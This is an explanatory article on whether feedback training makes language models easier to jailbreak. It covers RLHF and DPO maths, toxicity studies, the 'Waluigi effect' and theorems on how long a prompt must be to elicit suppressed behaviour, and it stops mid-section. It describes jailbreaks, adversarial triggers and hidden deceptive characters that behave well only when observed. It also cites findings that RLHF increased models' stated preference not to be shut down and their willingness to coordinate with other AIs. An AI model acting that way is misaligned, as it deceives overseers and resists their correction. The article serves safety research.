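# Why reinforcement learning from feedback can make language models easier to prompt into hateful, dangerous or conspiratorial speech

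## Feedback training and the claim about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and training then makes the first model more likely to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Companies use RLHF to make chatbots more helpful and to stop them from producing hateful, dangerous or conspiratorial text. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that this training can also make such text easier to bring out with the right prompt. One version of the argument is called the "Waluigi effect", after the Nintendo character who is a villainous counterpart to Luigi.

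### From text prediction to a chatbot

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Its developers feed it a huge amount of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust it until it gives high probability to the words that come next. This process does not train it to answer anyone. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted OpenAI's base model GPT-3, in French, to write a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 instead produced several more story assignments, a plausible continuation of a page of writing exercises.

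"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Its three-stage training method became the usual one.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came first. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses. OpenAI did not use the model's own outputs at this stage.

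Next, OpenAI built a reward model, the learned scorer that stands in for human raters. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For each pair in which the contractors preferred response y⁺ to response y⁻, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

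−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even split among raters. If the scores differ by 3 points, it predicts that 95% will prefer the higher-scoring response. The reward model only roughly approximates raters' preferences. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings were not in their training data about 70% of the time.

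The last stage is the reinforcement learning itself. The model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's probabilities so as to

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

π is the model in training, or more exactly the probability π(y|x) that it gives to each response y after prompt x. π₀ is the starting model, normally the one that came out of SFT. E is the average over the training prompts and the responses that π generates to them. KL( π ‖ π₀ ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] over those same prompts and responses. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as π moves away from π₀. The KL penalty is λ · KL( π ‖ π₀ ), where the number λ sets its strength. Without this penalty, training can lead the model to produce odd text that the reward model overrates, or to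 give one high-scoring answer to every prompt. InstructGPT's objective had one more term, which continued to reward ordinary text prediction so that the model would not lose other skills.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to practical use:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best possible model, π*, is therefore the starting model with every response reweighted by its score. Suppose that 60% of the starting model's probability lies on harmful responses, each scoring 3 points below every harmless response. With λ at 1, the harmful share falls to about 7%. With λ at 0.5, it falls to about 0.4%. The share stays above zero for any finite gap in scores, so harmful responses that the starting model could give become rarer but remain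 possible. Real training only approximates this solution, on prompts like those in the training set, so its effect on unusual prompts has to be tested.

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to remove the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The formula derives the best model from the scores, so it can also be rearranged to recover the scores from the model. Up to a constant that cancels in any comparison, r(x, y) equals λ · log[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]. Putting this into the reward model's training rule gives a loss that involves only the language model and its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises that loss on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the KL penalty is still implicit in DPO, because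 the loss compares the model with π₀.

With AI feedback, another language model judges the pairs instead of a person, using a written rubric. The training that follows can be the same as with human feedback, so an argument based on the training objective should apply to both. Here, "safety-trained model" means any model trained with SFT, DPO, RLHF or some mixture of them to avoid harmful output.

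### Why a base model produces harmful text

People write hateful, dangerous and conspiratorial things on the web, so a model that predicts web text well must be able to predict those too. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, gave five early base models the first halves of sentences from web pages and had each model continue every opening 25 times. An automatic classifier scored the results for toxicity. Even when the opening was innocuous, the chance of at least one toxic continuation ranged from 44% to 60%, depending on the model. After toxic openings, it ranged from 82% to 90%. The classifier is known to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions minority groups, so these figures may be too high. To test the effect of training data, the researchers trained the small model GPT-2 further on only non-toxic documents, and its chance of producing at least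 one toxic continuation from an innocuous opening fell from 48% to 23%. Training it further on toxic documents instead raised that chance to 77%.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, had GPT-4o label three million pages from three large web datasets used for training, and found that between 2.1% and 4.1% were toxic. Their scheme separates a page's subject from its purpose, so an article on why some people believe the Earth is flat counts as neutral discussion, while a page that spreads health disinformation counts as toxic. Apart from its category for sexual content, the scheme gives workable definitions of hateful, dangerous and conspiratorial speech.

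| Kind of speech | What falls under it | Share of pages, across the three collections |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Promotion of racial or ethnic hatred, endorsement of terrorism, targeted harassment | 0.2–0.3% |
| Dangerous (crime) | Guides to financial fraud, promotion of illegal markets, methods for exposing people's private details | 0.7–0.9% |
| Dangerous (self-harm) | Romanticised suicide, promotion of eating disorders, instructions for substance abuse | 0.4–1.6% |
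| Conspiratorial | Health disinformation, political radicalisation, pseudoscientific indoctrination | 0.2–0.6% |

The last row covers more than conspiracy theories in the strict sense, and GPT-4o was noticeably less accurate on hateful and conspiratorial pages than on toxic pages overall. Still, small percentages of such a large collection amount to a lot of text. When Mendu and colleagues gave six recent base models more than 10,000 openings from such pages, 26.7% of the results were harmful. The figure was 76% when the opening was toxic, but this overstates the models' contribution because the label covered the opening and the continuation together.

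Base models do refuse some harmful requests, however. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three base models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The models explicitly refused 16% to 48% of the harmful queries in one collection, and gave harmful answers to 33% to 48% of the requests in another, the standard test HarmBench.

How often a base model responds harmfully also depends on how it was trained. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), an ordinary base model completed 44% of unsafe prompts harmfully, compared with 11% for one whose developers had built safety measures into the text-prediction stage. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a baseline of only 9.9% on a different test, which a similar approach cut to between 1% and 3%. A fair comparison therefore has to pair each feedback-trained model with the base model it came from.

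### Jailbreaks, triggers and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to withhold. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a request to play a character who has no rules. Others contain an adversarial trigger, a string that makes harmful answers more likely when added to a request. Attackers find these triggers by automated search after training has finished.

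"Trigger" can also mean a backdoor trigger, a word or phrase that changes a model's behaviour because somebody planted the link in its training data. A backdoor trigger that works mostly shows that the planting succeeded. Only adversarial triggers can count as evidence about side effects of normal safety training, because they exploit weaknesses that nobody put there on purpose.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given kind of prompt. Despite the name, the prompt can be the bare request. Counting refusals doesn't measure the same thing, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing harmful, as GPT-3 might by continuing a request with more requests. General caution doesn't predict resistance either. Across 21 models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (r = −0.03)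 between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. One model refused 41% of the harmless requests and still complied with 12% of the harmful ones.

### The claim in its two founding forms

The claim took shape in the spring of 2023, when users were trading jailbreaks for ChatGPT and Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had turned hostile in public conversations. Cleo Nardo (2023) stated it as a general rule in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, published on the forum LessWrong on 3 March: once developers have trained a model to have some desirable property, "it's easier to elicit the chatbot into satisfying the exact opposite". Nardo argues that specifying a character in detail also provides most of the information needed to specify its opposite.

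The rule is about training, but the post's main worked example is a chatbot that has only been prompted to hate croissants. Nardo discusses RLHF later, with varying confidence. In the body of the post, Nardo writes that RLHF "might be making the chatbots worse", and in the conclusion that it is "an irreparably inadequate solution to the AI alignment problem" if the post's theory is correct.

A mathematical version followed nearly seven weeks later. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Levine and colleagues (2023) cite Nardo's post and treat a model's output as a blend of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. They prove that, under their assumptions, some prompt can always make the badly behaved part dominate, and that the prompt length they can prove is enough shrinks as the two parts become easier to tell apart statistically. Under the heading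 "RLHF can make things worse", they then propose that training a model to favour desired sentences over undesired ones makes the two parts easier to tell apart.

They did not prove that last step, which concerns RLHF. They offer an intuition and "leave this as an open conjecture for follow up work". They are less careful in the abstract, where they say the framework hints at the mechanism by which RLHF makes a model more prone to such prompts, as though that increase were already established.

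Both texts also rely on experiments by Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that some unwanted behaviours increased with more RLHF. Nardo's examples from that work include a stated preference not to be shut down and a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Nardo does not list hate speech or dangerous instructions, so in early 2023 the claim about harmful speech rested mainly on theory and on anecdotes about jailbreaks.

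### Three meanings of "more vulnerable"

Neither founding text settles what a trained model is supposed to be more vulnerable *than*, or by what measure. At least three different statements can hide behind the phrase:

- (a) The trained model produces more harmful output than its base model does under the same prompt.
- (b) Harmful output rises by more in the trained model than in the base model when someone adds an attack.
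- (c) Training opens the way to new kinds of prompt, which work only because of that training.

An invented example shows how far these can come apart.

| | Plain request | Request with attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Trained model | 2% | 50% | 48 points |

The trained model is much worse than the base model on the size of the rise (b), because the attack adds 48 points to its rate of harmful answers and only 10 to the base model's. It is better on the amount of harmful output (a), with a lower rate in both columns, so someone who wanted harmful text and had access to both models would choose the base model.

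The rise is also steep partly because the starting rate is low. A model that starts at 2% can rise by 98 points, while one that starts at 60% can rise by only 40. Any training that works well on plain requests and less well on attacks will produce this pattern, even without opposite characters or sharpened distinctions. A large rise is therefore weak evidence for Nardo's theory or for Wolf and colleagues' conjecture. It does matter to a company that tests its chatbot only with plain requests, because the 2% rate it finds would badly understate the 50% rate under attack.

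More harmful output from the trained model than from the base model under the same prompt would be a far stronger finding. In the example, the trained model's rate under attack would have to pass 70%. Wolf and colleagues' argument allows for this outcome because, if training sharpened the distinction enough, a prompt too short to make the base model produce harmful output could make the trained model do so.

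Prompts that work only because of training (c) need a different kind of evidence, because the table cannot show why the attack succeeded. In a trivial sense, every prompt that gets around refusals depends on the training that produced them. The interesting prompts are those that use something the training added.

InstructGPT is an early example. Ouyang and colleagues found that it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both models were told to be respectful. Without that instruction, the two were about equally toxic. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, most likely because training had made it better at following instructions. OpenAI had also told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request was potentially harmful. The result shows that a model trained to follow instructions can also follow harmful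 ones. This is a real vulnerability, but it gives little support to the idea that suppressing a trait strengthens its opposite.

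## The argument from opposite characters

Nardo's argument rests on simulator theory, an account of language models already circulating on LessWrong. Text on the web comes from novelists, forum users, advertisers and many others, and the best prediction of the next word depends on which of them is writing. Simulator theory therefore treats a model as a blend of all the processes that could have produced the text so far. The people who appear in that text, real or invented, are "simulacra", or characters. On this view, a base model has no fixed character, and a prompt changes the weight of each possible character in the blend.

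### How a prompt reweights characters

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* describes the reweighting as roughly Bayesian, which means that a character gains or loses weight according to how well it explains the prompt. In simplified notation:

P(next words | prompt) ∝ Σ P(c) · P(prompt | c) · P(next words | prompt, c)

The sum runs over all characters c. P(c) is the weight a character has before any prompt, P(prompt | c) is the probability that this character would have produced the prompt, and the last term is the probability that it would continue with the words in question. Suppose a polite character starts with 30% of the weight and a rude one with 70%. If the polite one is six times as likely as the rude one to produce the opening line of a conversation, its share rises to 72% after that line and the rude one's falls to 28%.

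Nardo concludes that a prompt can get good answers only if it contains something that any source of bad answers would be unlikely to write. Praising the character who answers doesn't always achieve this. Nardo's example is Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000. Such people exist only in fiction, often in bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes to move the plot along. Jane may therefore give worse answers than a character whom the prompt simply calls smart and honest. Claiming in the prompt that the story is completely true doesn't help, because a novelist could write that too.

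The premise that a model holds many characters still has serious defenders. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn to simulate diverse characters during text prediction, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, describes the same process as choosing one character from an enormous cast of heroes, villains and others. But this premise doesn't establish that drawing out the Assistant makes its opposite easier to reach, so Nardo needs a further argument for that claim.

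### Three reasons to expect an opposite

In Nardo's croissant example, one character in the prompt tells Bob that Bob hates croissants, and Bob agrees. Someone who read this on the first page of a novel might guess that Bob lives under a "breakfast tyranny" and secretly loves croissants. A model continuing the text should therefore blend two versions of Bob. Nardo calls the sincere croissant-hater the "luigi" and the pretender the "waluigi". Nardo gives three reasons to expect the pretender, and presents them as one explanation put in three ways.

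One reason is that rules tend to appear in text where people break them. A forum that bans discussion of pink elephants has probably had trouble with pink elephants, and a country with laws against motorbike gangs probably has motorbike gangs. Nardo argues that a model learns this general pattern and applies it to rules it was not trained on. The pink elephant example is convincing because hardly anyone would otherwise mention pink elephants. It is less clear what a ban on racist posts implies, because racist posts are common without a ban and the ban may equally be a sign of a well-moderated forum. Nardo gives examples of the pattern but no counts of how often it occurs.

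The next reason is that once a character has been described, describing its opposite takes little extra information. Nardo represents a character as a list of traits, each with a number for its direction and strength. ChatGPT, for instance, gets +0.8 for politeness, −0.7 for racism and −0.2 for deceitfulness. Nearly all of the information is needed to define traits such as politeness and racism, and very little to specify the sign. Nardo first states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Once a model has the luigi, the extra program needed to produce the waluigi is much shorter than one that produces it from scratch.

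Suppose a character has five traits, each picked from a million possible traits. Specifying the traits takes 20 bits each, or 100 bits in total, and specifying their signs takes another 5. Someone who already has the character can reverse it with at most 5 bits, instead of the 105 needed to specify the reversed character from scratch. But 5 bits are also enough to specify any other combination of signs, so the exact opposite is not much easier to reach than the 30 other variants. This matters because a complete reversal of ChatGPT would also be stupid, and a user who wants dangerous instructions needs a character that is still intelligent but no longer has scruples.

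A shorter description also helps little if the bad character was already easy to find. Nardo suspects that the right measure is "semiotic complexity", which is −log₂ P(c), where P(c) is the model's own prior weight for the character. Common characters have low complexity by that measure, and rude and racist speakers are common on the web. Gehman and colleagues' base models often produced toxic text from innocuous openings, though they had no polite assistant character to invert. The argument from description length therefore works better for an elaborate and unusual villain than for ordinary hate speech.

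Nardo's remaining reason comes from the study of plots. Stories pair heroes with villains who have the opposite traits, so a reader can guess the villain from a description of the hero. In *101 Dalmatians*, the kind, dog-loving Roger and Anita are followed by the cruel Cruella de Vil, who wants the dogs for their fur. But Roger and Anita never turn into Cruella, whereas a chatbot that starts producing hate speech has to change character itself.

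That calls for a different plot, in which a character who seemed good was bad all along. One commenter on the post thought this twist was more common than the reverse, in which a villain turns good. Others replied that fiction is full of reformed villains and gruff characters with kind hearts, but nobody in the discussion counted how often each twist occurs. Another commenter pointed out that writers usually plant clues before a twist, so every page without a clue should make the twist a little less likely.

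The three reasons are less alike than Nardo suggests. If developers removed all fiction from the training data, as one commenter proposed, the pairing of heroes and villains would largely disappear. But the data would still contain forum rules and laws, and reversing a sign would be as easy as before.

### Whether the bad character must take over

Nardo also conjectures that the waluigi is an "attractor", meaning that in a long enough conversation the model will end up as the bad character and stay there. Good behaviour never rules out a pretender, who can say anything the sincere character would say, but a single declaration of love for croissants rules out the sincere Bob. As evidence, Nardo cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which, in the examples Nardo had seen, never turned friendly again after becoming hostile.

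Commenters quickly found a mistake in the reasoning, and one illustrated it with a small example. The good character always writes the letter A, the bad one writes A or B with equal chance, and the two start with equal weight. The good character is twice as likely as the bad one to write an A, so each A doubles the odds on the good one. As the bad character's weight falls, a B becomes less likely.

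| A's in a row so far | Weight on the bad character | Chance that the next letter is B | Chance of a B within that many letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 11% | 5.6% | 43.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 49.95% |

The last column approaches 50% but never passes it, just as if a coin toss at the start had chosen the character for good. The risk shrinks fast enough here that it may never come true, whereas Nardo had reasoned that a risk which recurs with every word must eventually do so. In general, the chance that the bad character ever reveals itself cannot be higher than its starting weight.

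The example assumes a perfect memory, but a real model can take into account only a limited stretch of recent text, its context window. Other commenters used this limit to defend the conjecture. Suppose that the window holds ten letters, and that the bad character, once it has written a B, writes only B's. After ten A's, the bad character has a weight of 1/1025. Further A's can't lower that weight, because each new A pushes an old one out of the window. Until a B appears, each new letter therefore has a 1 in 2,050 chance of being one, so a B is certain to appear eventually. From then on, the window always contains a B and the good character never returns.

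This defence is mathematically sound but has limited practical relevance. With a window of 100 letters instead of ten, the average wait for a B would be about 2.5 × 10³⁰ letters. A better-disguised character, which writes B only once in a hundred letters, would still have 27% of the weight after 100 A's. But limited memory matters only once the text is longer than the window. In a conversation that fits inside the window, the model still has access to all the text, so the 50% ceiling applies.

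Nardo accepted much of this, and wrote in the comments that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable". A model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* (Nardo, 2023), published later that month, treats the limited-memory case more formally. Its toy model has one friendly token and one unfriendly token (a token is a word or piece of a word). The bad character produces the friendly token with some probability until an unfriendly one appears in the window, and then produces only unfriendly ones. Whatever the window holds at the start, it eventually fills with unfriendly tokens. However, Nardo describes such states as neither the only ones where a model can get stuck nor the most likely.

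A switch might also not be permanent. The toy models make it permanent by assuming that the good character never says anything bad. In fiction, good characters sometimes pretend to be villains, so a hostile line need not rule them out completely. Nardo replied that the model probably assigns little probability to such double agents, and that they would still give out forbidden information while pretending. The second point is fair for harmful speech, because instructions for a crime are just as dangerous when the character giving them is secretly good.

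Nardo also came to think that characters that misbehave at random, like the one that writes B half the time, had probably not survived training. The remaining bad characters would behave well until triggered by a phrase, which would be different for each character. This revised claim fits jailbreaks better than the original conjecture did, because it is about what a prompt can bring out rather than what happens if a conversation continues. It is also much harder to test, since any amount of good behaviour is consistent with a character that misbehaves only after an unknown phrase.

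### What RLHF does to a character that hides

Nardo's case against RLHF depends on characters who pretend. Raters score what a model writes, and a pretender writes what the raters want when observed. Bob, for example, would hide his love of croissants from the breakfast police. Pretenders therefore earn the same scores as sincere characters, and Nardo concludes that RLHF "selects for the waluigi along with the luigi".

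One commenter's summary helps show how much follows from the argument. A model might give a third of its weight each to Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser, the openly villainous monster of the Mario games. If RLHF removed Bowser, whose answers score badly, and left the balance between the other two alone, Luigi and Waluigi would each grow from a third to a half. The total weight on bad characters would fall from two thirds to a half. Waluigi, the hidden character, would have a larger share than before, but RLHF would not have favoured him over Luigi.

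To show that RLHF makes matters worse in a stronger sense, Nardo would have to explain why training makes the pretender more likely relative to the sincere character. A commenter asked for a causal path by which RLHF would favour deceptive characters in particular, and gave a deliberately silly example. A character that acts like Luigi and then starts ranting about toaster ovens would also get good scores for its Luigi-like answers, yet nobody worries that RLHF favours such characters. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced the responses that it scored. If a character never appeared in training, or never wrote anything that set it apart from Luigi, then training gave it no boost relative to Luigi. The high scores it would have received had it appeared have no effect on the model.

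One commenter in the thread replied by comparing RLHF to killing off the misbehaving characters in a population of a thousand, after which the survivors notice and learn to deceive. Another commenter objected that training doesn't work like this. A model has one set of parameters, which training adjusts in small steps, not a crowd of separate characters that can watch one another.

The most concrete answer was a conjecture about the model's internal workings. Suppose some internal quantity X is positive throughout training, and a component of the model turns positive X into good behaviour. RLHF strengthens this component because good behaviour is rewarded. If an unusual prompt could make X negative, the same component might produce the opposite behaviour, which training would never have corrected because it never came up. RLHF would then help cause the bad behaviour, because rewarding good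 behaviour strengthens the component that produces both.

The commenter who proposed the conjecture had some preliminary evidence. A small reinforcement-learning system, trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, became incompetent when one extra input moved far from its training value. In the small language model GPT-2, certain units that normally took only slightly negative values could become positive with the right prompt. Another commenter replied that dropping the pole was not the opposite of balancing it, because a waluigi would have to pursue the reverse goal with skill. Neither test involved a language model trained with RLHF, so the conjecture remained possible but undemonstrated.

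The objection about missing reinforcement is limited, because training that never touches a hidden character doesn't suppress it either. Nardo's weaker claim, that RLHF "will fail to eliminate deceptive waluigis", therefore still holds for any that exist and never misbehave in front of a rater. The stronger claim, that RLHF makes chatbots worse, needed other evidence. Nardo cited the experiments of Perez and colleagues, as well as observations by a writer called Janus that RLHF makes models more likely to fall into repetitive patterns. A commenter pointed out that the models Janus had documented were not trained with RLHF.

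### Which parts depend on RLHF

All three reasons for expecting an opposite character apply to any character described in a prompt, as does the dispute about whether the bad character takes over. Only the argument about hidden characters and raters is specific to RLHF. Nardo connects the general reasons to RLHF by treating prompts, fine-tuning and RLHF as interchangeable sources of "optimisation pressure" that can each single out a character.

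Prompting and RLHF may not be interchangeable. A prompt is text, and a model can continue any text as though it were fiction. If a company opens every conversation with a list of things its chatbot must never say, the list might resemble the start of a story about a rebellious machine. RLHF changes the model's parameters without adding text to the conversation, so it gives the model nothing to continue as a story. Nardo wrote in the comments that if RLHF or fine-tuning could make a model treat certain statements as undoubtedly true, "that's a big chunk of the alignment problem solved".

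A related objection to Nardo's conclusion is based on simulator theory itself. If opposite characters appear because a model imitates stories, then training that makes it less of an imitator should make them rarer. Nardo replied that RLHF does not stop a model from being a simulator. Simulator theory can't settle this disagreement because it describes models trained on text prediction, and the question is what further training does to them.

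The argument from description length applies more easily to RLHF, since it does not depend on how a model interprets a text. Training that clarified a model's concept of politeness could also clarify its concept of rudeness. One commenter doubted that RLHF teaches a model much about either. Text prediction involves far more training steps, and RLHF may only steer the model among things it has already learned. In that case, the model could already produce rudeness before RLHF, and RLHF has not made rudeness any easier to describe.

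Successful jailbreaks of public chatbots can't distinguish between these possibilities, because companies usually combine RLHF with written rules in the prompt. More capable models are also better at following strange prompts, which could make them easier to jailbreak even without an opposite character. The same commenter suggested testing this more directly by writing down predictions in advance, then comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions without knowing which is which.

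## Mathematical models of suppressed behaviour

Nardo's argument leaves open how much prompting it takes to bring out bad behaviour, and whether RLHF increases or reduces that amount. Both questions can be answered with mathematical models, at least under their assumptions. The simplest model comes directly from the RLHF objective.

### What the training objective implies

Take a single prompt, and suppose that every bad response to it scores g points below every good one. The odds of a bad response are its probability divided by the probability of a good response. In the formula for the best possible RLHF model, the factor Z(x) cancels out of these odds, which leaves:

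odds after training = odds before training × exp(−g/λ)

With a reward gap g of 3 points and a KL penalty weight λ of 1, training divides the odds of the suppressed behaviour by about 20. A larger gap or a weaker penalty reduces the odds further, but no finite gap brings them to zero. Reducing even odds to one in a million requires g/λ to be about 14.

The formula applies to each prompt separately. Under any prompt, including a jailbreak, a model trained perfectly with RLHF therefore produces harmful responses less often than its starting model, as long as those responses score lower than good ones.

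The trained model can still show a steeper rise under attack. Suppose an attack raises the starting model's rate of bad responses from 60% to 99%, which multiplies the odds by 66. If the gap between the models stays at 3 points of log-odds, the same attack also multiplies the trained model's odds by 66, and its rate goes from 7% to 83%. The trained model's rate rises by 76 percentage points and the starting model's by 39, even though the attack was equally strong against both.

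Real training can depart from this ideal in two ways. First, g measures the reward model's scores, not actual harm. On a strange prompt, the reward model may give good and bad responses similar scores, and then training gives no protection. It may even score a harmful answer above a refusal, because it has learned to score helpful answers highly, and then training makes the harmful answer more likely. Second, real training only approximates the best possible model, and only on a limited set of prompts. Anyone who argues that RLHF makes harmful output more likely than it was before has to rely on one of these departures.

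### The pull of the starting model

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, blame the KL penalty for the harmful responses that remain after training, because it pulls the trained model towards an SFT model that can still produce them.

One analysis splits a prompt into a concept, such as a particular crime, and a query, which is the way the prompt asks about it. An attacker may change the query but not the concept. The analysis proves that a base model that imitates its training text well will also imitate the harmful responses in that text. It then assumes that safety training leaves those responses with some probability, and that an attacker can shift the model's response probabilities by a limited amount. From these assumptions, it derives a minimum chance that the attacker finds a jailbreak.

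This minimum grows with the attacker's reach, and with the number of possible harmful responses relative to safe ones. It shrinks if training reliably produces models that are very safe on the concept in question. If training does this well enough, the minimum falls below zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", therefore overstates the result. The theorem also doesn't compare a model before and after training, so it can't show that training made anything worse.

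The proposed remedy changes what the KL penalty compares. For harmful prompts only, Su and colleagues replace the term KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) with

KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|xₛ) )

where xₛ is a safer version of the prompt x. In their main experiment, xₛ is x with an opening sentence that asks for a response in line with ethical standards. The trained model still sees the original prompt, but the penalty now pulls it towards what the starting model would say after the safer one. If the safer prompt cuts the starting model's harmful share from 60% to 20%, a gap of 3 points with λ at 1 brings the share down to about 1.2%, instead of 7%. Su and colleagues argue that the change can erase some harmful responses completely. This would require the starting model to give them a probability of exactly zero after the safer prompt, which language models of the usual design don't do.

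The experiments testing this idea used DPO, starting from a publicly available SFT model. They covered plain harmful requests and ten kinds of attack, including adversarial triggers and jailbreaks written by people or by other language models. The requests came from two standard collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

| Attack success rate | SFT model | After ordinary DPO | After modified DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
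| HarmBench, plain requests | 32.3% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, average of all 11 kinds of prompt | 44.5% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| AdvBench, plain requests | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvBench, average of all 11 kinds of prompt | 40.1% | 28.4% | 20.9% |

The modified version did better on average, with little loss of general helpfulness. However, these results come from the best of four opening sentences. With the worst of the four, the averages were 41.9% and 29.0%, about the same as for ordinary DPO. Adding the best sentence to every training prompt, harmless ones included, raised the HarmBench average to 43.3%. The starting point for harmful prompts seems to matter, but the size of the benefit depends on details the theory doesn't cover.

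The table also offers a small test of whether ordinary preference training makes a model easier to attack. On HarmBench, DPO raised the success rate for five of the 11 kinds of prompt, by half a point to four points, while the average fell. On AdvBench, it raised the rate for only one kind, by two points. Rises this small are weak evidence that DPO makes a model easier to attack, and the starting point was an SFT model, not a base model. The work of Su and colleagues does, however, explain why suppressed behaviour survives training.

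### A mixture of a good part and a bad part

Wolf and colleagues go further and calculate how long a prompt has to be to bring suppressed behaviour back. They call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. It starts with a score B(s) for every sentence s, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, on one kind of behaviour at a time. The model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence that it writes. Before any prompt, the model's probability for a text is

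P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

where P₋ is the badly behaved part and P₊ the well-behaved one. The prior weight, α, is the share that belongs to the bad part. The proof then takes three steps.

In the first, a prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the bad part after a prompt s are

[ α / (1 − α) ] × [ P₋(s) / P₊(s) ]

This is Nardo's reweighting of characters, limited to two. A prompt that is much more likely under the bad part than under the other shifts weight onto the bad part.

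The second step shows that a strong enough prompt exists. Suppose the bad part generates a text one sentence at a time. By the definition of the distinguishability, β, each new sentence adds more than β, on average, to log[ P₋(s) / P₊(s) ], so after n sentences the average total is more than nβ. At least one text of n sentences must reach this average, and the bad part is more than exp(nβ) times as likely as the good part to generate that text. This text serves as the prompt.

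The third step turns weights into behaviour. Once the bad part has nearly all the weight, the model's average score is close to the bad part's average score. The difference is at most 2 · [ (1 − α) / α ] · [ P₊(s) / P₋(s) ], which is less than (2/α) · exp(−nβ) for the chosen prompt. To bring the difference below a small number ε, it is enough for the number of sentences to reach

n = (1/β) · ( log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4 )

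The logarithms are natural ones. The argument needs only log 2 at the end, and the 4 leaves a little to spare.

In this formula, log 1/α is the good part's initial advantage, and β is how much each sentence reduces it. If α is one in a million and each sentence reduces the advantage by exactly 5, the bad part's weight is 0.015% after one sentence, 2% after two, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. Because the sufficient length depends on α only through its logarithm, making the bad part 100 times rarer adds less than one sentence to that length. Having the model write 100 responses and show only the best one adds the same amount.

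Wolf and colleagues also prove versions of this result for more realistic settings. If a company opens every conversation with a protective prompt, the length of user prompt sufficient to bring out the bad behaviour grows in proportion to the length of the protective prompt. In a back-and-forth conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies are added to the text and count as evidence for the good part, so the user has to write more to outweigh them. Both versions need extra assumptions about how the two parts differ.

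The main theorem applies only if the bad part has a negative average score after every possible prompt, which is a demanding condition. This excludes the character at the centre of Nardo's argument, who behaves well until something triggers a change. In the Mario comparison, the theorem covers Bowser, the open villain, but not Waluigi. The theorem therefore can't confirm that hidden opposites exist or that RLHF favours them.

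The theorem also does not establish that a real model is such a mixture. One can always divide a model's output into two groups of sources, but the groups may not differ in the way the theorem requires. To provide supporting evidence, Wolf and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of LLaMA 7B, a small open model. Across 100 kinds of behaviour, it distinguished statements of desired and undesired behaviour with an average accuracy of 95%. But a model can represent that distinction without its output being a weighted sum of a good speaker and a bad one.

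### The conjecture about RLHF

RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer, which lowers α and increases the prompt length sufficient to elicit that behaviour. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF also raises β, which would reduce the sufficient length.

The formula for the ideal RLHF model doesn't predict this by itself. If the reward gap g is the same after every prompt, training lowers the log-odds by g/λ, which has the same effect as reducing α and leaves β unchanged. For β to rise, the gap must shrink as the prompt gets longer, so that each bad sentence both favours the bad part and reduces the protection from training. This is plausible, because a long run of bad sentences may look unlike anything in the training data. But even if the protection disappears entirely, the trained model only returns to the level of its starting model. For it to become worse than that, the gap would have to turn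 negative, or training would have to fall short of the ideal in some other way.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, and on its chat version, which Meta had trained with RLHF. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they approximated it by fine-tuning models on statements, collected by Perez and colleagues, that expressed the unwanted side of a behaviour. They report results for two behaviours, "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration".

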